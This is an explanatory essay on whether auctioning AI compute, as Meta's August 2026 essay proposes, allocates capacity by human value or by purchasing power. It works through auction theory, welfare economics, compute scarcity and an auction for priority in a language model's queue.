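# Whether auctioning AI compute aggregates human values or only purchasing power

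## Meta's proposal to auction AI compute

Chatbots and AI agents run on specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Most companies that own compute allocate it through fixed prices, monthly subscriptions and usage limits. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, proposed an auction. He claimed that bidding would direct compute to the uses that people as a whole value most. A sceptic would answer that bidding only reveals who has the most money to spend. The same dispute arises over auctions of other things that many people need, such as radio spectrum and electricity.

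The proposal takes up three sentences of Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay that Zuckerberg signed on August 10, 2026. The essay is about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human capacity, which he expects people to be using within a few years. He wants everyone to have a personal agent, an AI system that works toward one user's goals. Free versions will reach billions of people, he writes, and those who want to pay for more will use a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says the auction will guarantee everyone "the lowest price possible" and send capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable", so that the benefits of superintelligence spread widely.

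### Scarcity and the second-price auction

Meta's customers would bid for inference, which means running a model to answer requests or carry out tasks after it has been trained on large amounts of data. A model produces its output in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each token requires a new round of calculation. An agent that works on a task for hours therefore uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers a question.

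A company can build more data centers over several years, but its supply of chips on any given day is fixed, and it cannot store unused computing time for later. When requests exceed that supply, some users wait, some get a smaller model and some get nothing. Zuckerberg expects this to continue, and Meta's essay states that there will "always be a finite amount of compute". On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he described the company's new personal agent, Muse, as very compute-intensive to run, and said that building the capacity to serve more than a billion people would take the next few years.

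A standard way to sell one scarce item is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one hour of heavy agent use is for sale. An advertising agency bids $60, a freelance translator bids $40, and a father who wants to read up on his daughter's rare illness bids $12, which is all he can spare. The agency gets the hour and pays $40.

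Charging the second price means that nobody gains by misstating what the hour is worth to them. If the agency bid $35 hoping for a bargain, it would lose an hour worth $60 to it that it could have had for $40. If the translator bid $65, she would win but pay $60 for something worth $40 to her. Because other people's bids set the price and your own bid only determines whether you win, you may as well bid your true value. Economists call an auction with this property truthful. The property holds only for bidders who can afford to bid their value, and the father may well not be one of them.

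Under the same rule, if several identical hours are for sale and each bidder wants only one, every winner pays the highest losing bid. "Dynamic" presumably means Meta would rerun the auction as demand changes, so the price would rise in the afternoon and fall at night.

### Three promises that can conflict

A low price, valuable uses and wide benefits are separate outcomes, though Zuckerberg presents them as if one mechanism delivered all three. The example of the three bidders shows that some can occur without the others.

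The winner of a second-price auction pays the least that would still have won, ignoring ties, so in a sense the agency does get the lowest price possible. But this guarantee applies only to winners. To win, the father would have had to bid more than $60, and he would then have paid $60. The price is also the lowest only for a given supply, which the seller chooses. With two hours for sale instead of one, the agency and the translator pay $12 each, and the seller collects $24 instead of $40. With three hours, there is no losing bid, and the price drops to zero or to the seller's minimum. A seller with three idle hours and no minimum price would therefore earn most by offering only one.

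Low prices also conflict with sending capacity to the highest-value uses, because a price sorts bidders only if some of them can't afford it. If Meta charged a flat $10 an hour instead of the auction's $12, all three bidders would want an hour. If only two hours were available, the bidders would have to queue or draw lots, and the father might get an hour ahead of the agency.

High value also does not imply wide benefit. Suppose two hours are for sale and the agency values a second hour at $45. The total value in money is $105 if the agency gets both hours and $100 if the agency and the translator get one each, so the highest total comes from serving only one customer. Zuckerberg may mean that the free versions, rather than the auction, will spread the benefits, and his wording allows that reading. The promise would then depend on how much compute the free versions get, and Meta's essay gives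 no figure.

### What the proposal leaves open

Zuckerberg names no auction format, and the format matters when a bidder wants more than one unit. Suppose again that two hours are for sale, that the agency wants both, and that every winner pays the highest losing bid. If the agency bids honestly, it pays $40 for each hour and comes out $25 ahead. If it pretends to want only one, the price falls to $12 and it comes out $48 ahead. So it hides part of its demand, and an hour worth $45 to the agency goes to the translator, who values it at $40. A more complex format, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, removes this incentive by charging each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. Here the agency would bid honestly, pay $52 for both hours because the other bidders would have valued them at $40 and $12, and come out $53 ahead.

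It is also unclear what the company would sell. The phrase "intelligence and compute" could mean tokens, chip time, a place nearer the front of the queue or use of a better model. Losing a bid for a place in the queue would mean a few minutes' delay, but losing a bid for the best model could mean no access to it at all. Nor is it clear who could bid. Individuals would face a very different market if they had to bid against advertising agencies and not only each other. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, also remarked that Zuckerberg had not specified the auction's parameters, and it found no compute figure in his text.

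The proposal also leaves open how much compute would reach the auction. Zuckerberg wants the leading AI companies to put enough capacity into self-improving AI to stay competitive and to commit the "significant majority" to people's individual goals, but he doesn't say how large that majority should be. On the October call, Meta listed other uses for the same chips, including services for businesses and its own advertising and recommendation systems. Zuckerberg said the company had not yet found the limit of what compute could usefully do in those systems. Someone at Meta has to decide how to divide the capacity among these uses before anyone bids for the remainder.

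The law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) builds her criticism on this point in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. She argues that under Zuckerberg's plan, the technology companies decide how to allocate compute, and everyone's personal agent depends on the few firms that control it. She wants those firms to publish how much capacity they control, who gets it (themselves included) and on what pricing terms. Something like this seems necessary for outsiders to check the promise of the lowest possible price, since a seller can raise the price by holding back compute. Goodman also suggests duties to serve customers without discrimination, and a supply of public compute that no company controls. One form of public compute would be "civic compute credits". Much as US cable companies had to set aside channels for public use, the owner of each new data center would set aside a share of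 it for nonprofits, local governments and educational institutions, which would not have to bid for that compute.

### What Meta has sold since

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of the auction. Meta has sold AI at posted prices, which the seller fixes in advance. The company was interested in selling compute before the essay was published. Dina (2026) reported in *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word* that in July Meta unveiled Meta Compute, a plan to sell computing capacity to outside customers.

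Meta launched Muse on September 8, at first only in the United States. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) connected the launch to the August essay and noted that critics had derided the essay as fantastical. Muse had a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). A week later Meta added Meta One, a wider set of plans for businesses, creators and heavy users of AI, priced from $2.99 to $499 a month (Bell, 2026, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*).

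The prices of the two Muse plans had not changed by mid-November, when *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) described a new feature for paying users. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026), citing a report by the news site TechCrunch, says the cheaper plan includes 500 million tokens a week and the more expensive one 3 billion. The more expensive plan therefore provides six times the tokens for five times the price. Heavy users get this small bulk discount at all hours, whereas in an auction their demand would raise the price at busy times.

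Software developers pay by the token, also at posted prices. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reported in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI* that Meta cuts its lower rate from $1.25 to $0.10 per million tokens for customers who let it train on their data. With this 92% discount, some customers provide data in place of most of the money they would otherwise pay for compute.

Zuckerberg described the business model for Muse on the October call. Most people should get the product free, and Meta will take a fee, which it expects businesses to pay, on purchases it helps arrange. People who want the most advanced models or extra tokens will subscribe, as will companies that want additional features. This model doesn't include an auction, though Meta could later let bids set the price of the extra tokens.

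### The case for bidding, and Daly's objection

The best argument for the proposal is that nobody at Meta knows whether one stranger's request for an hour of compute matters more than another's, and most people would not want Meta to judge. Meta's essay argues more generally that the record of democracies and markets offers "no single objective answer" to what makes a life good, so each person should be free to set their own priorities. The same distrust of central judgment also informs Zuckerberg's view that alignment, making AI act on the goals it is meant to serve, should mean serving each user's goals rather than the company's. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, published the same day as the essay, he said centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise.

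Bidding uses knowledge that only users have. A translator with a deadline tonight can bid high today and low tomorrow without having to explain why. People whose tasks can wait will run them at night, when the price is lower, which frees chips for more urgent tasks. The usual alternatives make less use of this knowledge. A queue favours whoever has time to wait, and a lottery gives an idle whim the same chance as an emergency. If company staff chose between requests, they would have to rank other people's purposes, which is what Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

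In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Jeremy Daly, who advises companies on building with AI, objects that auctions send resources to "whoever pays the clearing price" (the price at which the amount buyers want equals the amount for sale) rather than to what people collectively value. He adds that the wealthy will get more intelligence if it stays scarce enough to auction, and that there will be nothing left to auction if it becomes truly abundant. He also thinks Zuckerberg uses the word "access" both for a free assistant that plans weekend recipes and for the compute needed to discover drugs or run a company, which lets him avoid discussing who gets capacity that matters.

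Daly describes auctions correctly, but his description doesn't settle the argument. The people who pay the clearing price could also be the people who value the compute most, and the two groups would overlap a good deal if everyone had the same money to spend. The objection depends on bidders having unequal purchasing power. The dilemma is also a little oversimplified, because compute can be plentiful at night and scarce in the afternoon, when an auction would still be useful. But Zuckerberg himself says that compute will always be finite, so he has to defend using an auction when compute is scarce.

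Daly also predicts that employers will outbid workers, because they have far more capital. Zuckerberg is more optimistic, reasoning that if people can use AI to invent very valuable things, it will make more sense to devote scarce compute to that than to automating existing jobs. As a counterexample, PPC Land points to Meta's own Advantage+, a system that automates work ad buyers used to do and that was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter of 2026. This shows that one kind of automation brings in a lot of money, but not that automation earns more per hour of chip time than invention would. Neither Daly nor Zuckerberg has figures for that comparison.

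PPC Land also observes that Zuckerberg compares a world in which one person has superintelligence with a world in which everyone has it, as in his example of the superintelligent lawyer, but does not address a world in which access is broad but unequal. A free tier with an auction on top would produce that kind of access.

### Three tests

The idea that an auction directs compute to what people collectively find most valuable combines several claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

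**Does the compute go to those willing to pay most?** Willingness to pay is the most money that a person or firm would give up to get something. An auction can fail even this test, as the agency that hides its demand for a second hour shows. The result depends on the auction's rules, how well bidders know their own values and whether they can afford to bid them. Theory and experiments can answer this question fairly well. An auction that passes maximises total willingness to pay, the sum of the winners' values in money. Papers on auctions usually call this sum "welfare", though that word suggests more than willingness to pay.

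**Does willingness to pay track how much people benefit or care?** The father's $12 bid reflects what he can spare. With the agency's bank balance, he might have bid $500 for the same hour. The agency's $60 bid reflects the profit it expects, and finding out what the hour does for anyone would mean tracing that money to its owners, staff and clients. No auction rule can close the gap between what people bid and how much they benefit or care, because the gap can remain even when every bid is honest. Its size will vary with the good and the bidders, and researchers need evidence from outside the auction to measure it.

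**Could those affected accept the weight each person gets?** Adding up bids counts people in proportion to what they bid, so somebody with nothing to bid counts for nothing. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question, and it would remain even if bids tracked benefit well on average. The answer may depend on what is for sale. The father might not mind losing an hour of video editing to the agency but object strongly to losing an hour of medical research. He might also accept the auction if the free version already gave him most of what he needed. Zuckerberg's word "collectively" implies that the outcome is in some sense everyone's choice, including the father's, but he could fairly question how much his $12 influenced it.

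## What a sum of bids measures

The father's $12 bid reflected both how much an hour of compute would help and how much he needed the money for other things. Every bid combines these two factors, and a little algebra shows how they affect an auction's outcome.

### From benefit to bid

Let b_i be the amount that a service adds to person i's well-being, and let λ_i (the Greek letter lambda) be the amount that one more dollar adds. Economists call λ_i the marginal utility of money, and it is usually higher for the poor than for the rich. Paying a small sum w costs the person about λ_i × w in well-being. The service is worth buying as long as that cost is less than b_i, so the most she would pay is

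w_i ≈ b_i / λ_i

and in a truthful auction this is what she bids.

Economists call an auction efficient if it serves the bidders willing to pay the most. Such an auction maximises the sum of b_i/λ_i for the available supply, where b_i is the benefit to person i's well-being and λ_i is how much an extra dollar would add to it. A planner who could see everyone's well-being and wanted to increase the total as much as possible would maximise the sum of b_i instead. The auction therefore weights each person's benefit by 1/λ_i. If a dollar does ten times as much for a poor bidder as for a rich one, the rich bidder's benefit gets ten times the weight.

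Economists often describe this using welfare weights, which are how much a dollar of benefit to each person counts in a social total. A sum of bids gives everyone's dollars a weight of one. To recover the planner's total, you would have to multiply each bid by the bidder's λ_i, which gives a poor bidder's dollars more weight than a rich bidder's.

When one person compares her own tasks, λ_i is the same for all of them, so she bids most for the task that helps her most. Bidding therefore works well for getting people to move their less urgent work to the night. The difficulty arises only when we compare people for whom a dollar is worth different amounts.

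### Ana, Cara and Ben

A numerical example needs an assumption about how the value of a dollar falls as income rises. A common one is that well-being grows with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount. For someone with income y, one more dollar then adds 1/y. If she gets the service without paying, her well-being is ln(y) + b. The most she would pay is the sum w that leaves her exactly as well off as if she had gone without:

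ln(y − w) + b = ln(y), which gives w = y(1 − e^(−b)).

For small b this is close to y × b, or b/λ again.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara all want the same block of compute. It would help Ana as much as a 2% raise, Cara about as much as a 0.6% raise, and Ben about as much as a 0.5% raise.

| | Income | Benefit (b) | Bid | Bid if everyone had $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10,000 | 0.020 | $198 | $990 |
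| Cara | $50,000 | 0.006 | $299 | $299 |
| Ben | $100,000 | 0.005 | $499 | $249 |

Ben wins and pays Cara's bid of $299. The auction ranks the bidders in reverse order of benefit. With two blocks for sale, Ben and Cara win, with bids totaling about $798 and a combined benefit of 0.011. Serving Ana and Cara instead would have produced a combined benefit of 0.026 but only $497 in bids.

In the last column, the three bidders have the same income. With equal incomes, bids in this model always follow the order of benefit, because w rises with b when y is fixed. The auction's rules are the same in both cases, and everyone bids just as honestly.

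Ana has $10,000, so she could afford to outbid Ben. She stops at $198 because, beyond that, giving up rent or groceries would hurt her more than the compute would help. So the order can reverse even when nobody runs out of money, and a hard limit like the father's makes the problem worse.

These numbers are invented, so they don't show how often this happens. Ana's benefit is four times Ben's, but her income is a tenth of his. She would outbid him if her benefit were a little over ten times his, or if she earned about $25,200. She would also outbid him if the value of a dollar fell more slowly with income than the logarithm implies, for example if a dollar were worth a third as much to Ben as to her instead of a tenth. An auction ranks people correctly by benefit when they differ more in how much they benefit than in how much they value a dollar.

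### Prices and dispersed knowledge

The planner in this comparison is imaginary. Meta cannot observe anyone's b, and if it asked, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Hayek (1945) argued for prices on these grounds in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He held that the knowledge needed to allocate resources is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, like the shipper who makes a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers. Society, he wrote, has to use its resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

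Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose someone finds a new use for it, or a source of supply disappears. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know why it rose. Compute could work the same way. If a hospital starts running more agents one afternoon, the price goes up, and a student who sees the higher price puts off rendering a video until midnight. Neither the student nor Meta needs to know about the hospital.

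Hayek considers it very significant that the users of tin needn't know why it has become scarce, and he is right as far as coordinating their plans goes. But the price of compute would rise just as much if a rich man set a hundred agents to work on the decor of his holiday home, and the student would give way to him just as she did to the hospital. A bid conveys the ratio b/λ, and nobody can recover b from it. Under the price system, people rank their own ends, but their incomes determine how those ends rank against other people's.

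This doesn't refute Hayek, who was comparing the price system with central planning. He wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative that leaves people as free to choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge, though he also thought people were still far from making the best use of the price system. His argument is a strong one against having Meta's staff decide whose request matters more, but it applies equally well under any distribution of purchasing power. If Ana, Cara and Ben had equal incomes, their bids would still carry all the local knowledge that interested Hayek.

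### Compensation that nobody has to pay

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded many of his fellow economists that science cannot compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This threatened most economic advice, since almost every policy hurts somebody. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the dispute came to centre on Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which made bread cheaper but cost landlords money. Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community gained on balance from the repeal only if everyone counted as equal in some sense, and Robbins considered that assumption unwarranted.

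Nicholas Kaldor answered the following year that economists could do without it. A change passes Kaldor's test if the people who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, as the economist Allan Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Kaldor thought that whether they should actually pay compensation was a political question. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, adopted the test and built a theory of economic policy on it.

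An efficient auction does well by this standard. If Ana already has the block of compute, she would need about $202 to sell it, and Ben would pay up to $499, so moving it to him passes the test. If Ben has it, he would need about $501, and Ana would offer at most $198, so moving it to her fails. The test favours Ben, as the auction does, without comparing anyone's well-being.

But in Meta's auction Ben would pay Meta, and Ana would get nothing. Hicks acknowledged that reformers had usually not paid compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He thought no principle of distribution could command general agreement, so he did not conclude that they must always pay. He advised considering each reform together with some scheme of compensation, including the cost of that scheme, and approving the reform only if the whole package looked good. By that advice, anyone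 assessing a compute auction would need to know where the revenue goes.

When the stakes are larger, the test's result can depend on who has the compute to begin with. Suppose an agent could use it to work out a treatment that would do as much for Ana as multiplying her income by 2.7 (b = 1), while for Ben the same compute is worth about a 10% raise (b = 0.1). If Ana has it, she would want $17,183 to give it up, and Ben would offer only $9,516. If Ben has it, he would want $10,517, and Ana, who is poor, could offer only $6,321. Neither transfer passes the test, so whoever starts with the compute keeps it. If Meta owns it and holds an auction, Ben outbids Ana. In this case, the claim that capacity goes to its most valuable use depends on Meta having owned it first.

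Bids also leave out people who don't take part. Hicks, following the economist Arthur Pigou, noted that other people's activities affect all of us in ways nobody pays for. If Ana used her compute to find the source of her town's water pollution, her neighbours would benefit, but her bid would reflect their benefit only as much as she cared about it. Someone running a scam would bid his expected takings and ignore his victims' losses.

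### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the compensation test can give contradictory results. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) illustrates this with an example by the philosopher Jules Coleman. A man has two units of wheat and a woman has one unit of cotton. A project would leave him with one unit of wheat and her with two of cotton. Both would prefer one unit of each good to two units of either.

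The project passes the test because the woman could give the man one unit of cotton, which would make him better off than before and leave her with the one unit she started with. But once the project is complete, reversing it also passes. The man would again have two units of wheat and could give the woman one. She would prefer one unit of each to two units of cotton, and he would be no worse off than under the project. To avoid this contradiction, Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails.

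Just and colleagues argue that such reversals hardly matter in practice. If what the economy can produce stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people want less of as they get richer. If a project changes what the economy can produce, a reversal requires that the project expand some possibilities while shrinking others. Reversals also can't happen if the winners actually compensate the losers. Feldman, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, is more pessimistic, and describes a related paradox that Robin Boadway found in 1974. In it, the sum of everyone's gains and losses in money is positive whichever way the economy moves between two efficient states. Feldman considers this the rule whenever relative prices change and people substitute cheaper goods for more expensive ones. The two accounts measure different things, because Boadway values gains at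 market prices, whereas Just and colleagues ask how much of a good each person would give up with the other quantities held fixed.

Neither problem seems serious for an auction of an afternoon's compute. One block of compute barely changes other prices, and in the Ana and Ben example, a move and its reverse never both pass the test. The paradoxes are a bigger problem for larger claims, such as the claim that allocating most of the world's AI by auction would make society better off. An allocation on that scale could change wages and prices throughout the economy, and therefore what a sum in dollars means. Even without the paradoxes, Ana would still not have been compensated.

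### Whether a larger total is better

Arnold Harberger offered a more pragmatic defence in 1971, when he asked his fellow economists to agree on three conventions. They should value a good at what buyers would pay for it, value its cost at what suppliers would accept, and normally add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. If analysts instead choose their own weights for different people's gains and losses, two with different politics can reach opposite verdicts on the same dam. Weights can also justify a lot of waste. Someone who counts Ana's dollar as ten of Ben's should approve a scheme that takes $9 from Ben and delivers $1 to Ana, even though an ordinary tax could move the money with a much smaller loss.

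Hicks had already pointed out that any sum needs weights, and that equal weights "are just one possible system of weights like the rest". He complained that Alfred Marshall and Pigou, who did believe in adding up satisfactions, ignored differences between rich and poor in the marginal utility of money when they did the adding. In the logarithmic example, counting all dollars equally means counting Ben's well-being ten times as much as Ana's. An analyst can still use the convention and report separately who gained and who lost, and the word "normally" allows for exceptions. Zuckerberg goes further with the phrase "collectively find most valuable", which presents the total as the whole group's judgment.

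The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner defended the total as an ethical standard. He argued in the 1970s that judges should aim to maximise society's wealth, meaning the value of everything in it, measured by what people would pay or accept. Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, replied with a story about a book that Derek would sell for $2 and Amartya would buy for $3. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek. Society's wealth has gone up by a dollar, but Dworkin sees no way in which things have improved. In a second version, Derek is poor and ill, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Taking it from him still increases society's wealth, even though Amartya is rich and will probably never read it.

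Dworkin concluded that wealth is not a value at all, even one to be traded off against justice. An ordinary sale is attractive because the seller agrees to it and gets the money, but in his story Derek does neither. An auction isn't theft, and losing bidders keep their money. But when Ben outbids Ana, the total goes up and, as with Derek, none of the increase reaches her. If the outcome is good, the reason must be something other than the size of the total, such as what Meta does with the revenue.

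Posner also appealed to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket accepts the risk of losing, and people might accept a rule that sometimes goes against them because they expect to gain from it overall. This is a decent argument for auctions among bidders with similar incomes, who would take turns winning as their needs changed. It is much weaker for Ana, who loses to Ben whenever her benefit is less than about ten times his. Dworkin had no objection to auctions as such, and soon afterwards he based his theory of equality on an auction in which everybody starts with an equal budget.

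### Redistributing in cash

Many economists would accept all of this and still recommend the auction. If Ana is too poor, they would rather give her money than change the price of compute. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) make this argument about legal rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30% income tax, and a court adopts an inefficient rule that moves another 1% of their income to the poor. High earners then lose 31 cents of each extra dollar they earn, so the rule discourages work as much as a 31% tax would. But it also causes waste in the activity it governs, which the tax would not.

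They illustrate this with accident law. Under an efficient rule, accidents cost everyone $1,000 a year. Under a redistributive rule, the poorest people pay $500 less and the richest, who earn $100,000, pay $1,000 more. If incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the redistributive rule wastes $250 per person, because it leads the rich to take too much care and the poor too little. The government could bring back the efficient rule, raising each person's tax by what they gain from the switch or lowering it by what they lose. Everyone would then be exactly as well off as before, with the same reason to work. Revenue would rise from $8,000 to $8,250 per person, and the government could use the extra $250 to make everyone better off.

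The same logic applies to compute. If Meta charged according to income, a raise would increase your compute bill much as it increases your tax bill, and some compute would go to people who valued it less in money. Suppose instead that Meta auctions the block to Ben for $299 and the money goes to Ana. Her well-being rises by about 0.029, compared with 0.020 if Meta had simply given her the compute, and Ben is about 0.002 better off even after paying. Both of them prefer this to a free block for Ana. (If Ana knew that the auction's revenue would come to her, she would have a reason to bid the price up, so it would be better to fund her payment from general taxation.)

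But this works only if Ana actually gets the money. Kaplow and Shavell mention the objection that political power may keep taxes from redistributing as much as they should, but they decline to say what courts should do about it. For compute, redistribution is even harder. Zuckerberg wants to reach billions of people, and if Ana lives in Kenya and Ben in California, no tax authority can move $299 from Ben to Ana. Economists have also worked out conditions under which rationing a good does better than selling it at the market price when cash transfers fall short.

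An income tax also depends only on income. The father with the ill daughter pays the same tax as any other man who earns as much, though his need for compute may be a sign of hardship that the tax authority can't see. Kaplow and Shavell allow that a subsidy can be worthwhile if it encourages people to work, and so offsets some of the discouragement that taxes cause. Compute that people use mainly for their jobs might qualify, but the reason to subsidize it would be the effect on work, whether or not the users were poor.

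### Comparing benefits across people

The claim that the auction picked the wrong winner assumes that Ana's 0.020 gain in well-being and Ben's 0.005 gain are on the same scale. Suppose Ben feels everything ten times as intensely as the example assumed. The compute then adds 0.05 to his well-being, more than it adds to Ana's. A dollar also adds ten times as much to his well-being, so b/λ is unchanged and he still bids $499. Ben would make the same choices with his money on either scale, so bidding data can't show which scale is right.

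Murray Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, describes how Pigou and others reasoned that because an extra dollar matters less to a man as he gets richer, it matters less to a rich man than to a poor one. Robbins objected that this conclusion compares two different people, rather than one person at two incomes, and so requires an ethical judgment. Hicks agreed, and compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles.

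*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons on commonsense grounds. People make them constantly, as when a parent decides which child needs more help. To justify the auction's choice in the example, Ben would have to feel things more than four times as intensely as Ana, and there is no obvious reason why intensity should rise with income. If the two are unrelated, a dollar will be worth more to the poor on average, although any single comparison could be wrong.

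Someone who rejects all such comparisons can still defend an efficient auction because it leaves no mutually beneficial trades undone. If Ana held the compute and could sell it, she and Ben would both prefer a trade at, say, $300. Hicks defined an optimum as a state in which nobody can be better off without making someone else worse off, and he stressed that there are indefinitely many, each with a different distribution of wealth. Giving the compute to Ben is part of one optimum under the incomes in the table, and giving it to Ana is part of another under equal incomes, but the sceptic has no basis for ranking the two.

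For the same reason, the sceptic can't endorse Zuckerberg's claim about what people collectively find most valuable. Adding Ben's $499 to Cara's $299 compares the two people in dollars. Feldman notes that economists treat money, but not utility, as comparable between people, and that these two assumptions don't fit together well. A consistent sceptic could still judge an auction by whether everyone gets some minimum amount of compute, or by whether its users would agree to the rules. Replacing bids with votes would avoid weighting people by income, but Kenneth Arrow proved that no method that uses only people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

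## Bidding for a place in a language model's queue

AI companies mostly ration inference with rules and fixed prices. Rate limits cap how much each customer can use in a given period, and requests wait in a queue at busy times. Software developers can usually choose among two or three service tiers. A priority tier costs more and gets requests served sooner when traffic is heavy, while a batch tier costs less and returns answers within a day.

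Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, reports the prices listed on October 31 by one large model router, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The median priority price was twice the standard price for the same model, and the median batch price was half. Zhu points out that these ratios stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so a half-price batch tier costs the same at three in the afternoon, when chips are scarce, as at three in the morning. But on one public marketplace, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. A company that built enough capacity for that peak would use only 69% of it on average. Fixed tiers also lump together customers with very different needs. If the translator with a deadline tonight and a firm that would pay ten times as much both buy priority, they join the same line.

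Companies already bid to rent whole machines. The cloud company Mithril rents out spare machines fitted with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, in a sealed second-price auction. Mithril's *Spot auction mechanics* gives an example with three machines and bids of $23, $21, $16, $13, $12 and $8 an hour. The top three bidders win, and each pays $13, the highest losing bid. If two more machines become available, five bidders win and the price drops to $8. If the supply instead falls to two machines, the price rises to $16, and the $16 bidder gets five minutes' warning before losing the machine.

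Customers can also bid for several machines at once, all or nothing. Mithril fills bids in order of the price per machine, which doesn't always maximise total willingness to pay. For example, if the $21 bidder needs all three machines, it would pay $63 an hour in total. But the $23 bidder takes one machine, so the $21 bidder gets nothing and the other two machines go to the $16 and $13 bidders. Together, the winners are willing to pay only $52 an hour.

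Amazon has more experience with this kind of market, having sold idle virtual machines at a varying price since 2009. According to Zhu, researchers found that an open market had not always set the early prices, and Amazon later replaced bidding with smoothed prices. Bidders can face prices that an open market didn't set whenever the seller runs the auction and keeps the bids secret.

### How scarce compute is

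Paying for priority is pointless when nobody has to wait, so the value of an auction depends on how scarce compute is. In May, a shortage looked close. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a model of a given size, was growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers processed.

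Epoch AI, a research group, also estimated that if all of Nvidia's newest chips ran one large open model, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million in reply to the very long ones that coding agents can send. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they alone would want between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI concluded that a crunch was "likely near" if the trends continued, and noted that Anthropic had already cut quotas at peak hours. It also stressed how uncertain the estimates were, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these token counts are, and more efficient models both lower costs and create new uses.

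By November, some rental prices were falling. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that SpaceX had cut the rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a post on a Chinese stock forum. SemiAnalysis had seen rents rising only weeks earlier. The post also cites an index by the data company Ornn, in which rents for three types of chip had fallen 9% to 24% from their autumn peaks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply".

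Other evidence is more mixed. *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Elon Musk as saying that rents were falling for deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, reports that some AI developers were reselling capacity they didn't need and that prices for multi-year contracts had dropped considerably. But McKay also cites a December 3 TechCrunch article that found rental indices fairly steady. Those indices mostly cover small specialised cloud providers rather than the large ones that dominate the market.

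The rental figures fit either a glut or a shortage next year, but they are evidence against a permanent severe shortage. At $9 an hour, a chip is still far from free, and a provider can have a long queue in the afternoon while other companies' servers go unrented. Even after the provider has rented more chips, loading a large model onto them takes minutes. The case for an auction therefore rests more on daily peaks in demand than on a worldwide shortage.

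### Ordering the queue

In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) designed what they describe as the first auction for priority in a language model's queue. The order of requests to a language model affects how much work the machine has to do as well as who waits, whereas the order of a queue normally affects only who waits.

Before a model writes an answer, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a memory called the KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, such as a long contract, the model can reuse those results. But the cache is small, so if unrelated requests come in between, the machine may discard the results and have to compute them again. Some serving software therefore groups requests that begin with the same text and finishes one group before starting the next.

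The auction keeps these groups together and uses bids only to order them. For each request, a user bids what moving from the back of the current batch to the front would be worth to them. Harris and colleagues assume that this value rises evenly with position, so getting halfway is worth half the bid. They define a request's priority as the share of the other requests that come after it, which is 1 at the front and 0 at the back. Groups with higher average bids go first, and within each group, requests with higher bids go first.

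Two lawyers with questions about the same contract bid $8 and $1, and a student with an unrelated question bids $5. The lawyers' average is $4.50, so the student goes first, followed by the $8 lawyer and the $1 lawyer. With three requests in the queue, passing one of them is worth half of the bidder's own bid. Putting the lawyers first would move both of them past the student, which is worth $4.50 in total, while putting the student first moves her past both lawyers, which is worth $5. Comparing averages gives the right answer because it accounts for how many people each group would delay.

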